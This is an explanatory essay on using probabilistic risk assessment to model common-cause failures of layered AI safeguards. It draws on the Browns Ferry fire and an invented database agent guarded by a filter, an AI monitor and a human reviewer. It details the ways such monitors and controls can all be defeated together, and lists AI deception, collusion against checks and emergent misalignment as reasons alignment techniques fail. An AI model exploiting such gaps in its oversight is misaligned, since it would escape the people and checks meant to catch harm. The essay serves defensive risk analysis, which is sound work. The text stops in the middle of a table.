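# Modelling common-cause failures of AI safety barriers with probabilistic risk assessment

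## How one cause can defeat several safety barriers

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely a complex system is to cause harm, and how much. An analyst lists the sequences of events that could end in an accident, then estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Nuclear and aerospace engineers developed the method in the twentieth century, and some researchers now want to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the work concerns safeguards. People who run a dangerous system normally protect it with several safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster. The remaining risk depends on how often they all fail on the same occasion. When a single cause disables several safeguards together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If such failures are possible, all the safeguards fail together far more often than they would if their failures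 were independent.

A barrier is anything people put in place to stop a hazardous event from causing harm, such as a sprinkler, a backup pump, a filter on a chatbot's output, or a person who approves risky actions. A demand is an occasion when the barrier has to work. The miss rate is the probability that a barrier fails when a demand occurs, so a backup pump that fails to start in 3 emergencies out of 100 has a miss rate of 3%. The joint miss rate is the probability that all the barriers fail on the same demand.

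### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing a hole in the wall between the cable spreading room, where the plant's control wiring comes together, and the building that housed the Unit 1 reactor. They had opened the hole to run extra cables through it. To check the temporary seal for leaks, they held a candle to it. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on the cable-room side, and the draught pulled the flame into a gap and lit the seal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), sent to other plants twelve days later, reports that the workers fought the fire where it had started and apparently did not realise that the draught was carrying it along the cables on the far side of the wall. Candles had started fires there before, and *A Short History of Fire Safety Research*, by Woods, Salley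 and Nowlen, reports that workers had beaten out each of them with a flashlight.

This fire burned for almost eight hours by their account, and almost seven by the NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*. The fire affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) placed the major damage in an area of roughly 40 by 20 feet, packed with wiring. Apart from the cables, the only direct damage there was a melted joint on an air line. Most of the plant's pumps and valves were therefore intact, but the operators could no longer power and control many of them. All of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems stopped working, and so did many of Unit 2's.

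The designers had foreseen that safety equipment might fail, so they installed it in two separate sets, or "trains", either of which could do the job. During the fire, as the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes, circuits serving both trains failed, which nobody had expected. The 1976 evaluation called this loss of duplicate equipment the most significant aspect of the damage. Cables for both trains ran through the same crowded corner of the building, so one fire there could reach both.

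The shared location also made it harder for the operators to make up for the lost equipment. They received false readings and could not trust indications that systems were starting and stopping. They were also reluctant to put water on the fire because they feared it would short out vital safety circuits. Once they used water, they quickly had the fire under control.

The reactor core survived. The operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure in Unit 1, then improvised by feeding it water with a condensate booster pump, which was not part of the emergency cooling systems. The water level fell from its normal 5.08 metres above the top of the fuel to a minimum of 1.22 metres. An analysis reproduced in the NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* lists several other pumps that the operators could have used, so the plant was probably further from a meltdown than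 the loss of its emergency systems suggests. Even so, the remaining protection came largely from improvisation, which is hard to credit in a risk assessment done in advance.

The regulator responded mainly by requiring duplicate equipment to be separated. A third set of pumps would not have helped if its cables had run in the same trays. One option in the rules that took effect in 1980 requires 20 feet between duplicate pieces of equipment, with nothing combustible in that space, and automatic fire detectors and extinguishers in the area.

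### Redundancy, diversity and defence in depth

The two trains follow the principle of defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, traces the idea to First World War trench warfare and dates its use in nuclear safety to the 1950s. In its glossary entry *Defense in depth*, the regulator (NRC) calls for layers that are both redundant and independent. An operator can easily install redundant layers that are not independent.

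Barriers are redundant when each is meant to be enough by itself. Two identical backup pumps are redundant, but a flaw in the pump's design could stop both. The usual remedy is diversity, which means using barriers that do the same job in different ways, so that a flaw in one is unlikely to be present in the others. The emergency cooling at Browns Ferry had some diversity, with high-pressure and low-pressure systems that used different equipment, but the fire disabled both kinds in Unit 1 because it destroyed wiring on which both relied. Diversity therefore gives little protection if the barriers all depend on the same power, signals or staff. An assessor who only counts barriers will miss these shared dependencies.

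A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more barriers from one shared cause. In a cascade, by contrast, the failure of one barrier causes the next to fail. Both happened in the Browns Ferry fire. In the cascade, the valves on Unit 1's main steam lines closed at about one in the afternoon, cutting off the steam that drove the feedwater pump, the last normal source of high-pressure water. The pump would have stopped even if the fire never reached it.

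An analyst can tell a cascade from a common cause by asking whether the second barrier would still have failed if the first had not. If the steam valves had stayed open, the feedwater pump would have kept its steam, so the link between them was a cascade. If the cables of one emergency cooling system had survived, the fire would still have burned the cables of the others, so those losses had a common cause. An engineer can interrupt a cascade by giving the second barrier its own supply, but a common cause calls for barriers that the same event cannot reach. Real accidents often involve both, and here the fire had itself damaged the controls of the steam valves. In either case, analysts can no longer estimate the risk by multiplying the barriers' separate failure rates.

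### What independence is worth

Suppose that a system has *n* barriers with miss rates *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on up to *m*ₙ. Two barriers are independent when knowing that one has missed a demand does not change the odds that the other misses it. If all the barriers are independent, the joint miss rate is the product of the separate rates:

joint miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the probability stays at 10%, and nine of the ten add nothing. Over a million demands, independent failures would give about a one in ten thousand chance of any harm getting through, while techniques that always fail together would let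 through about 100,000 harmful events. A single barrier with a 1% miss rate would let through a tenth as many.

The joint miss rate is the probability that the first barrier misses, times the probability that the second misses given that the first has, times the probability that the third misses given that the first two have, and so on. This formula holds whether or not the barriers are independent. If they are independent, each conditional miss rate equals that barrier's overall miss rate. In the ten-barrier example, the second barrier's conditional miss rate is 10% under independence and 100% under complete dependence.

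Testing the barriers one at a time cannot distinguish these situations, because each barrier misses 10% of its tests in both. More tests of the same kind only make the 10% estimate more precise. To learn about dependence, the tester has to test several barriers on the same demands and record which ones they miss together, or find a reason in the design to expect shared or separate failures. The main weakness of an argument that multiplies good individual test results is that the product can be wrong by a factor of a billion even if every result is correct.

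Most real systems lie between the extremes, and a few may lie outside them. The joint miss rate can never exceed the miss rate of the best barrier, but it can fall below the product of the individual rates if the barriers have complementary weaknesses. If two barriers each miss 10% of demands, the joint rate could be anything from zero, if they never miss the same demand, to 10%, if they always do. The product rule gives 1%, and an assessor needs evidence to choose that figure, just as for any other in the range.

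### Where PRA came from

When Congress created the NRC in 1975, the agency relied mainly on fixed design rules and did not estimate the probability of accidents. In October of that year, seven months after the fire, it published its first PRA, the *Reactor Safety Study*. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees, diagrams that break an accident into smaller events whose probabilities an analyst can estimate. The study persuaded the regulator that such calculations were feasible. The NRC kept its fixed rules, and a 1995 policy statement called for wider use of PRA to complement them and support defence in depth.

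Whether the method carries over to AI is disputed. Jackson and colleagues argue that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify how a system might fail before it fails, and that this is a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings, have opaque internal logic and can fail in ways that hide the error. They conclude that the method needs significant adaptation. This is a strong objection to any claim that an AI risk assessment is complete, but it has less force when an assessor takes one specified harm and a known set of barriers and asks what could defeat them all. Nuclear engineers did not start with a complete list of possible failures either. According to Woods and colleagues, few designers of the plants of that period recognised that a fire could seriously threaten safe operation.

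### Barriers around an AI system

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, connected to tools that let it run code, send messages or change files. Several barriers may keep a harmful request, or a harmful action the agent proposes, from causing damage. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. A filter screens what users send in, and another may screen what the model produces. An AI monitor, usually a second model, checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks or flags suspicious ones. A sandbox, a restricted computing environment, limits which files and networks the agent can reach. A human reviewer may have to approve certain actions or investigate flagged ones. Deployments vary, and a simple chatbot may have only the training and the filters.

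Developers appeal to layered safeguards when they explain why their systems are safe enough to release. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind invokes defence in depth in its published approach to preventing misuse, and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. The reasoning is sensible, since no single safeguard for language models is close to perfect. But the promised reduction in risk depends on the layers failing independently, and there are ordinary engineering reasons to doubt that they do.

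One possible common cause is a shared underlying model. The agent, the filters and the monitor may all be language models, and a company that already has a capable model has an obvious incentive to adapt it for the other jobs. Developers do something similar in training when they use one model to grade another's outputs, and Dung and Mai note that this works even when both models start from the same point. But a monitor that starts from the same point as the agent it checks may overlook the same things.

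The layers may also share infrastructure. If the filters, the monitor and the activity logs run on the same servers under the same administrator account, one faulty update or stolen password could disable all of them, much as one fire disabled both trains at Browns Ferry. Failures can also cascade from one layer to another. If human reviewers see only what the monitor flags, they will miss whatever it misses, so their review adds no protection in those cases.

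Dung and Mai's own analysis gives some indirect support to the worry. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several techniques at once. The comparison is theoretical and covers methods of training and design but not monitoring, so it does not show how often a deployed filter and a deployed monitor miss the same action.

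AI barriers also face deliberate attack, whereas the candle at Browns Ferry started the fire by accident. People who want to misuse an AI system search for requests that get past every layer, and they can repeat and share any they find. A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic may therefore be a poor guide to how often the barriers miss these requests.

Dependence also changes which barrier is worth adding. Suppose an existing monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding a second monitor that misses only 5% would leave a joint miss rate of 5% if the first monitor also misses all of those actions. Adding a cruder check that misses 30%, independently of the first monitor, would lower the joint rate to 3%. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that a less reliable technique can deserve research priority over a more reliable one if its failures overlap less with those of the techniques already in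 use.

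## Defining the harm and mapping the barriers

To judge how much protection a barrier adds, an assessor must first say what it should stop. Risk analysts therefore begin by describing the unwanted outcome narrowly enough that two people looking at the same incident would agree on whether it had happened. "The agent behaves safely" is too vague for this. The US nuclear regulator's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) recommends working with failures partly because complete failure is usually much easier to define than success. It also warns that the analysis becomes unmanageable if the outcome is too general and leaves out much of the system if the outcome is too specific. For the Minuteman missile, analysts needed only three unwanted events, one of them accidental ignition of the motor, to work through the whole design.

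In this example, a company lets an AI agent maintain its customer database. The company and all its figures are invented. The harm is that the agent deletes customer records or sends them outside the company. The hazardous event that starts the sequence occurs when the agent proposes a command that would do this. The barriers can still stop the command at that point. The company expects 100 such proposals a year.

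Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a well-formed scenario should also give the conditions that make the harm possible, the events, in causal order, that lead from those conditions to the harm, and the points where barriers may succeed or fail. One condition here is that the agent has permission to change the database. If the company withdrew that permission, the agent could not delete anything, whatever the barriers' miss rates.

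### What counts as one demand

In this example, a demand is one harmful command proposed by the agent. An agent may reword a blocked command and try again, and those tries are neither independent nor alike. Touzet and colleagues make the same point about phishing, where an attacker learns from the first 100 failures before making the next attempt. The assessor could instead count the whole episode as one demand, which the filter misses if any try gets through. A filter that misses 10% of single tries would then miss about 41% of episodes with five tries, even if the tries were independent. Either unit is acceptable if the assessor uses it for both the number of demands and the miss rates.

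Some harms also take several steps. The agent might copy records to a file in one command and email the file in the next, and a filter that checks each command separately might find nothing wrong with either. The assessor should treat the sequence as a single demand, or the count of demands will omit it. The invented company avoids both complications because its agent never retries and each harmful command does its harm alone.

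The 100 proposals a year are a frequency, while a miss rate is a probability and has no units. The NRC notes in its risk glossary that people sometimes incorrectly use "frequency" and "probability" interchangeably. Multiplying the yearly number of demands by the joint miss rate gives the expected number of harmful events a year, which is also a frequency.

The assessor must also say what each barrier has to do to count as working. The company has three:

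- A rule-based filter compares each command with a list of forbidden patterns. It misses 10% of harmful commands.
- An AI monitor, a language model that reads the command alongside the agent's recent activity, misses 5%.
- A human reviewer reads the command and approves or refuses it, and wrongly approves 2%.

Each barrier works only if it stops a harmful command before the command runs, so a correct alert that arrives a minute after the deletion counts as a miss. A company that takes its miss rates from detection tests may underestimate them, because a monitor that recognises 95% of harmful commands may stop fewer than that in time.

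### The event tree

An event tree starts from a hazardous event and branches on whether each barrier works. According to the NRC's *Event tree* entry, each sequence for a nuclear plant ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. The agency's risk glossary gives the example of a jump from an aeroplane. If the main parachute opens, the jumper lands safely and the path ends. If it fails, the tree branches again on the reserve parachute, and only the path on which both fail ends in a casualty.

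The company's tree has the same shape, with one more branch. It begins with 100 harmful proposals a year. The filter blocks 90 and passes 10 to the monitor, which blocks 9.5 of them on average, leaving an average of 0.5 a year for the reviewer.

| Path through the tree | Expected number a year | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks the command | 90 | No harm |
| Filter misses, monitor blocks | 9.5 | No harm |
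| Filter and monitor miss, reviewer refuses | 0.49 | No harm |
| All three miss | 0.01 | Records deleted or leaked |

The joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001 per demand. With 100 demands a year, the company should expect 0.01 harmful events a year, or one a century.

These numbers assume that the barriers fail independently, but an event tree can instead use a conditional miss rate at each later branch. When one failure affects how another comes about, Vesely and colleagues tell the analyst to label the later event "B given A", and with several events the label must include all the preceding ones. A company that fills in the monitor's branch with a rate from a general sample of harmful commands has assumed independence, perhaps without noticing.

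### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

An event tree shows that the monitor missed a command but not why. To find possible causes, analysts draw a fault tree, which starts from one failure and works backwards to the combinations of events that could produce it. As the NRC's *Top event* entry explains, each event across the top of the event tree is the starting point of a fault tree. In the parachute example, the fault tree for the reserve parachute goes back to events such as a tangled canopy, a broken rip cord and a dead battery. Analysts then enter the probability from the fault tree in the matching branch of the event tree.

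Analysts connect the events in a fault tree with gates. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to cause the one above. Under an AND gate, they must all occur. Vesely and colleagues also want every event to specify what goes wrong and when, so the top of the company's tree might read "the monitor fails to block a harmful command before it runs". Three things could lead to that, joined by an OR gate:

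- The monitor classifies the command as harmless.
- The monitor receives an incomplete copy of the command.
- The monitor's server is down, and the company has set the system to run commands when the monitor does not answer.

The last line contains an AND gate. With the opposite setting, a server crash would halt the agent's work but not let a harmful command through.

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the unwanted event, but only if every failure in it occurs. The monitor's tree has three minimal cut sets, two with a single event and one with a pair. Vesely and colleagues give the example of two pumps that send water to a reactor through one valve. The reactor gets no water if the valve fails closed or both pumps fail, so the valve failure is one minimal cut set and the two pump failures are another. Single-event sets usually deserve attention first,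 because one failure is enough to cause the unwanted event.

Analysts normally extend a fault tree down to the level at which they have failure data. For a pump, that may mean individual parts. For a language model, they have to stop much sooner because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, developers fit its internal structure to data and have no complete blueprint of its logic. "The monitor classifies the command as harmless" therefore stays a single event, and the assessor has to estimate its probability from tests of the whole model. Fault trees mark such an event with a diamond, the standard symbol for an event that the analyst has not developed further because it matters too little or because the information is unavailable.

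### One component under two branches

Suppose the filter and the monitor both receive each command from the same gateway program, which truncates very long commands. For 1% of harmful commands, the harmful part is cut off, and both barriers pass the rest. The reviewer reads the full command in a separate tool. The gateway's fault therefore belongs in the fault trees for both the filter and the monitor.

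Let G be the event that the gateway cuts off the harmful part. Let F be the event that the filter has no rule that matches the command, and M the event that the monitor misclassifies it. Both barriers miss when (F or G) and (M or G) occur. Multiplied out, this gives four combinations:

(F and M) or (F and G) or (G and M) or (G and G)

The last combination is simply G, since the gateway either cut the command off or did not. G is also enough to defeat both barriers, so "F and G" and "G and M" add nothing. What remains is

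G or (F and M)

so the two barriers have a minimal cut set that consists of one event. The separate fault trees did not show this, because in each of them G was only one of several ways in which that barrier could fail.

Evaluating the two trees separately and multiplying the results gives the wrong answer. The overall miss rates of 10% and 5% both include the gateway's 1%, and their product is 0.5%. G is the same event in both trees, so its two appearances coincide every time it occurs, in one command in 100. Multiplying the miss rates treats them as independent events, which would coincide in only one command in 10,000.

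The assessor can get the right answer by treating the gateway's two states separately. Both barriers miss the 1% of commands that the gateway cuts off. Of the other 99%, the filter misses about 9.1% and the monitor about 4.0%, so both miss about 0.37%. The total is 1% + 0.99 × 0.37%, or about 1.36%, nearly three times the product of their overall miss rates. With the reviewer's 2% miss rate included, the expected number of harmful events rises from 0.01 to about 0.027 a year.

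Tolo and Andrews (2025) describe the principle behind this split in *Modelling complexity in system safety*. Two events linked only through a third become independent once the third's state is known. When events have more complicated dependencies, Tolo and Andrews replace the product of the individual probabilities with a joint probability, taken from data or from a separate model of the dependent parts. They also observe that analysts often deal with the shortcomings of ordinary trees by making conservative assumptions, which leaves the result with an unknown margin of safety, or possibly none.

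ReliaSoft's *Minimal Cut Sets*, a help page for a commercial reliability program, calls counting a repeated event twice a common mistake. It warns that the program does not treat two boxes as one event just because they have the same name, so the user has to mark them as identical. The same mistake can occur between the branches of an event tree, a case covered in Vatn's (2011) lecture notes, *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems*. The assessor should join the fault trees along each harmful path, remove the repetitions, and put in the numbers last. This method assumes that someone already knows about the gateway, and searching for links that nobody has drawn is a separate task.

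### Where the mapping is hard for AI

Vesely and colleagues caution that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst considers most credible. This limit is more serious for an AI agent than for a pump, because an agent with broad access to a computer could delete records in ways that nobody has listed, such as writing a script that runs the following week. The assessor can define the hazardous event by its result, as "any command that would delete or leak records", which includes unfamiliar methods in the tree but does not help anyone recognise them.

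The count of demands is affected most. If the company counts harmful proposals from its own barriers' alerts, its figure of 100 includes only commands that at least one barrier caught. Suppose the agent also proposes five harmful commands a year that no barrier recognises. The tree would still give 0.01 harmful events a year, but the company would have five. Incident reports might eventually correct the figure, but a leak can go unnoticed for a long time.

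The tree can also mislead when one model has two roles. If the company builds its monitor from the same model as the agent, the tree still shows the agent at the start and the monitor as a separate, later branch. When the model misclassifies a harmful command as harmless in both roles, that error causes both the demand and the miss. A miss rate of 5%, measured on harmful commands that people wrote for a test, could be much too low for the commands that this agent proposes. The assessor should enter the shared misclassification as a single event that can both create the demand and defeat the monitor. Its probability is hard to estimate because the error occurs for only some commands, whereas a valve that is stuck closed fails on every demand.

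The baseline assumes that a human reviewer reads every command that the filter and the monitor let through, which is impractical if the agent issues thousands of commands a day. Many companies would instead have the monitor send only suspicious commands to the reviewer and let the rest run. The 5% of harmful commands that the monitor misses would then run without review. The reviewer would see the other 95% and wrongly approve 2% of them, which is another 1.9% of the total. Of the ten harmful commands a year that get past the filter, 6.9% would therefore run, so the company should expect 0.69 harmful events a year, 69 times the baseline.

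Only the order in which the barriers act has changed in this calculation, not how well each one performs. If the monitor blocked whatever it flagged, with no reviewer, the figure would be 0.5. The reviewer in this arrangement slightly increases the risk, so the company would need another reason to employ one, such as releasing harmless commands that the monitor stopped by mistake. An event tree with three barriers in a row would not show these effects. The assessor has to establish what each barrier receives, and from whom, before drawing the branches.

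### Preventing harm and limiting it

The three barriers in the example are preventive, because they act before the command runs. Mitigating barriers reduce the damage once harm has begun. Analysts often show both kinds in a bow-tie diagram, with a critical event in the middle, its causes and the preventive barriers on the left, and its consequences and the mitigating barriers on the right. Touzet and colleagues sketch one in which the critical event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Its preventive barriers include limits on computing resources, and its mitigating barriers include plans for shutdown and incident response. They classify human oversight as mitigating, whereas the company's reviewer is preventive, because the classification depends on which event the analyst puts in the middle.

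Whether a safeguard counts as a barrier in a given sequence can also depend on its speed. A monitor that reads the agent's logs every ten minutes could interrupt a transfer of records that takes an hour, but it would be too late to stop a deletion that takes a second.

An assessor who multiplies a mitigating barrier into the joint miss rate can badly understate the risk. Suppose the company keeps backups of its database, and restoring them fails 1% of the time. Multiplying 0.01 harmful events a year by 1% gives 0.0001. But backups cannot undo a leak. If half of the harmful events are leaks and half are deletions, the company should expect 0.005 leaks and 0.00005 permanent deletions a year, in total about 50 times the multiplied figure. The event tree therefore needs separate paths for deletions and leaks, with a backup branch only on the deletion path.

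## Searching for causes that barriers share

The company in the database example could account for its gateway because someone knew that it served both the filter and the monitor, but an assessor finds most shared causes only by looking for them. Nuclear analysts have a search procedure that depends on distinguishing the root cause of a joint failure from its coupling factor. The root cause explains why a component failed, and the coupling factor is the shared feature through which that cause reached several components.

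At Browns Ferry, the root cause was the candle flame, and the coupling factor was the space the cables shared. Banning candles would have removed that root cause but left the cables exposed to other fires. Separating the cables protects them from fires however they start, but it does nothing about a design error in both sets of pumps, for example.

Coupling factors are usually easier to search for than root causes. An assessor can inspect what two barriers have in common, but nobody can list everything that might start a fire or every mistake a language model might make.

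### Grouping the barriers and screening the causes

The classic account of how to search for shared causes is the NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), usually cited as NUREG/CR-4780. It has the analyst include a shared cause in the fault tree whenever the link between cause and effect is clear, as the company did with its gateway. Analysts often do this for fires, floods and mistakes in written procedures. They cover the remaining causes with a statistical allowance for shared failures, and must record which causes are in the tree to avoid counting them twice.

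To decide where an allowance is needed, the analyst sorts components into groups whose members could plausibly fail together. The guide's checklist of features to compare includes component type, manufacturer, location and surroundings, and the procedures for testing and maintenance. NUREG/CR-5485, a later guide, similarly has analysts look for components with the same mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Groups can also be too broad. A more recent NRC report, which cites NUREG/CR-5485, warns that modelling uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for shared failures, and it lists the definition of groups among the areas that need revised guidance.

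Under the 1988 guide, identical active components that back each other up always form a group. According to the guide, operating experience makes it reasonable to treat components of different kinds as independent once the analyst has identified those groups. That experience comes from equipment such as pumps and valves at nuclear plants, so it does not justify the same assumption for a filter and an AI monitor.

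Even for pumps, the guide makes an exception when components of different kinds contain identical parts. If two pumps differ only in their motors, the analyst should look inside the component boundary and put the common parts in their own group. An assessor who compares only component names will miss such parts. For example, a rule-based filter and an AI monitor may both rely on the same program to split a command into its parts. The company may also have written the filter's rules from the same list of past incidents that it used to train the monitor.

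The guide gives a similar warning about passive components, which analysts often leave out because active ones fail more often. Debris can block the strainers of several pumps at once, however reliable the pumps are. For an AI agent, an easily overlooked passive component might be the configuration file that determines which commands go to the monitor.

The analyst then matches groups with root causes. The guide sorts these causes by whether they affect similar equipment, anything staff operate under the same procedures, or anything in the same place. The matching produces a long list, which the analyst shortens by asking whether the group's failure would defeat the system, whether anything could trigger the cause, and whether the details of the plant make the scenario credible.

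Maintenance details can rule out a scenario. Suppose a crew services three pumps one month apart and tests each pump a month after its service. If the crew makes a mistake on the first pump, the test will probably reveal it before they can repeat it on the third, and possibly before the second. The analyst may therefore drop the scenario in which one maintenance error disables all three. The guide also allows analysts to drop some scenarios in which different people do the work, because repeating an error depends on how a person reads the procedure and on their fatigue, stress and ability. This reasoning fails if the procedure is wrong, because even careful people will then make the same mistake.

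The guide also requires a visit to the plant. For instance, moisture on an upper floor can run through unsealed cable conduits and damage equipment below, so an analyst may have to trace the conduits to learn whether they could carry water from the same source to redundant equipment. For an AI deployment, the closest equivalent is to inspect the live configuration and the list of who can change it, because the deployed system may no longer match the designers' architecture diagram.

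For the remaining scenarios, the analyst adds a shared-failure event to the fault tree with a deliberately high probability, then sets aside any that still contribute little. The guide suggests assuming that a tenth of a component's failures also disable the rest of its group. Software for large fault trees often discards combinations with very small probabilities, and multiplying the probabilities of three independent failures may give a number small enough to be discarded. An analyst who adds shared causes only to the combinations that are left can therefore overlook an important one.

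### Coupling factors around an AI agent

The table applies the search to the invented company's agent. Each row lists a feature that the barriers might share, an example of a cause that could spread through it, and a defence aimed at that feature. The barriers include the agent's own training because the developer relies on it to prevent harmful proposals.

| Coupling factor | A cause that could spread through it | Barriers it could reach | Defence |
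|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model or training data | The model treats an unusual way of exporting records as routine | Agent's training, monitor | A fixed limit in the database on how many records one command can delete or copy |
| Same safety policy text | The policy omits archived records | Agent's training, filter, monitor, reviewer | Test cases that the owner of the data writes from the definition of the harm, without consulting the policy |
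| Same sandbox or credentials | An intruder obtains one administrator password | Sandbox, filter, monitor, reviewer's approval tool | Separate accounts and servers, with no route from the agent's account to any barrier's settings |
| Same outside contractor | The contractor trains all its staff from one mistaken manual | Filter rules, reviewer | In-house staff for one of the two jobs |
| Same staff and deadlines | Before a launch, the team postpones tests and hurries approvals | Filter, monitor, reviewer | A limit on each reviewer's workload, and someone outside the project who decides whether tests can wait |
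| One update applied to everything at once | A new version alters the format of commands | Filter, monitor, reviewer's display | Updates to one barrier at a time, with a test on harmful commands before the next |

A defence in one row rarely helps in another. Separate accounts limit the damage from a stolen password, but the barriers behind them may still enforce the same faulty policy. Some defences also create a new coupling factor. If the company hires outside reviewers to shield them from its own deadlines, but chooses the firm that already maintains the filter's rules, the reviewers and the filter now depend on the same firm. The assessor should therefore repeat the search after each change.

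An error in the policy text affects the most barriers, and ordinary testing is least likely to expose it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI models that write, defend and attack software, Ghanem (2026) points out that errors in a specification pass every check made against that specification. In the company's case, the filter has no rule about archived records, the monitor classifies their deletion as permitted, and the reviewer, following the manual, approves it. If the testers also take their cases from the policy, all three barriers still score well. If two of the 100 harmful commands a year involve archived records, the company can expect two harmful events a year from this cause alone, instead of the 0.01 in its event tree. Ghanem recommends that the person who owns the underlying requirement review the specification and supply test cases drawn from the requirement.

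Staggered updates work like staggered maintenance of the pumps, and they too help only if the company tests each change before making the next. If it updates the filter one Monday and the monitor the next, it has to run harmful commands through the updated filter during the week, and someone has to look at the results. With quarterly tests, the same flaw would be in every barrier long before anyone could find it. Staggering also leaves the barriers on different versions for a while, so the company has to check that they still work together.

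### Causes in the organisation

System diagrams rarely include deadlines, staffing or contracts, so an assessor who searches only the diagram will miss two rows of the table. Records of past failures may not reveal these causes either. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026) note in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* that such records are sparse and do little to separate physical causes of shared failures from maintenance and organisational ones. They therefore simulated the causes directly.

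Bui and colleagues simulated a pair of emergency diesel generators over forty years in twelve-hour steps. They modelled one fault, a crack in a brass fitting in the lubricating-oil system. The crack grows with vibration and can start when a repair leaves the fitting misaligned. They used the simulation to estimate the fraction of failure events that disable both generators. The probability of an imperfect repair contributed far more to the uncertainty in this estimate than the physics of the crack did.

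The study concludes that maintenance is a principal driver of the dependence between the generators. Its result supports the slightly narrower claim that better information about repairs would improve the estimate more than better information about the metal. The result comes from a simulation of a single fitting, for which direct validation data are generally unavailable. Still, an assessor who had studied only the hardware would have missed the more useful information about repairs.

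The NRC applies similar reasoning when it judges how serious a plant operator's lapse was. If the lapse could have affected all the redundant components in a group, the regulator raises the probability it calculates for a shared failure. It reports that this increase is often a substantial part of the lapse's significance. An AI company that discovers nobody tested the filter after the last update could likewise ask who was responsible, and whether the same person or deadline also affected the monitor's tests.

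A seemingly harmless choice, such as displaying the monitor's verdict beside each command, can make the reviewer dependent on the monitor. Ghanem notes that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view no longer gives an independent one. The company could hide the verdict until the reviewer has recorded a decision, but this would slow the reviewer and, if the verdict helps on difficult commands, might raise the reviewer's own miss rate. The company would have to test both arrangements to know which gives the lower joint miss rate.

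### Different vendors with the same blind spots

Buying the monitor and the agent from different companies removes some coupling factors. The two models will probably have different update schedules, and a service failure at one vendor need not affect the other. Engineers have long used organisational separation as a sign of independence. IEEE 1012, a verification standard cited by Ghanem, requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, but two firms can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model.

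Ghanem divides what two AI systems can share into six dimensions: training data, model lineage, the training procedure and its vendor, the surrounding tools and prompts, the verification method, and the standard against which the check is made. Changing vendors addresses the training procedure and part of the lineage, but vendors typically train on overlapping public data, so their models can pick up the same habits. Ghanem describes an analysis of about 331,000 programs that nine leading models had written in C. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that researchers have also measured correlated errors across language models from different vendors.

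Each dimension needs a different check. The assessor can ask vendors how much their training data overlap, audit the tools and prompts that both systems use, and conceal the source of an output before asking a model to judge it, since models tend to rate their own outputs more highly. These checks don't require access to a model's internals, but vendors may refuse to describe their data.

Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding a second vendor. A fixed limit on deletions, for example, does not learn from data, so it cannot inherit a blind spot from the training data. But it protects only against the cases it was written for, and would not stop a leak of a few valuable records. Ghanem cautions that measurements exist for pairs of AI-written programs and for models that judge other models, but it is still a hypothesis that one family of models would fail together when it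 builds, defends and attacks the same software.

### Alignment techniques and their common failure modes

Alignment techniques are methods of training or designing an AI system so that it does not try to cause harm. In the company's event tree, they would reduce the 100 harmful proposals a year before any of the three barriers acts. The comparison by Dung and Mai covers seven of them:

- *Human feedback.* People rate a model's outputs, and training moves the model towards the outputs they prefer.
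- *AI feedback.* Another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation.* A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- *AI debate.* Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that persuades a human judge.
- *Representation engineering.* Researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
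- *Scientist AI.* This proposed system would explain observations and answer questions with stated uncertainty, without pursuing goals of its own.
- *Iterated amplification.* A person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result and repeats the process.

Of the seven conditions that could make the techniques fail, two concern the setting in which developers work. Developers may be unwilling or unable to pay a technique's cost, which Dung and Mai call a safety tax, or AI capabilities may reach extreme levels or jump suddenly. Three concern the systems' behaviour. A model may develop a strong tendency early in training to feign good behaviour, several systems may collude against the checks on them, or training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may produce bad behaviour in unrelated areas (emergent misalignment).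 The last two concern the training signal. Judging a task may be hardly easier than doing it, or a model may generalise dangerously, behaving well in situations like those in training and badly elsewhere.

The marks below come from Dung and Mai's discussion of each technique. "Yes" means that the condition could make the technique fail.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Dangerous generalisation |
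|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
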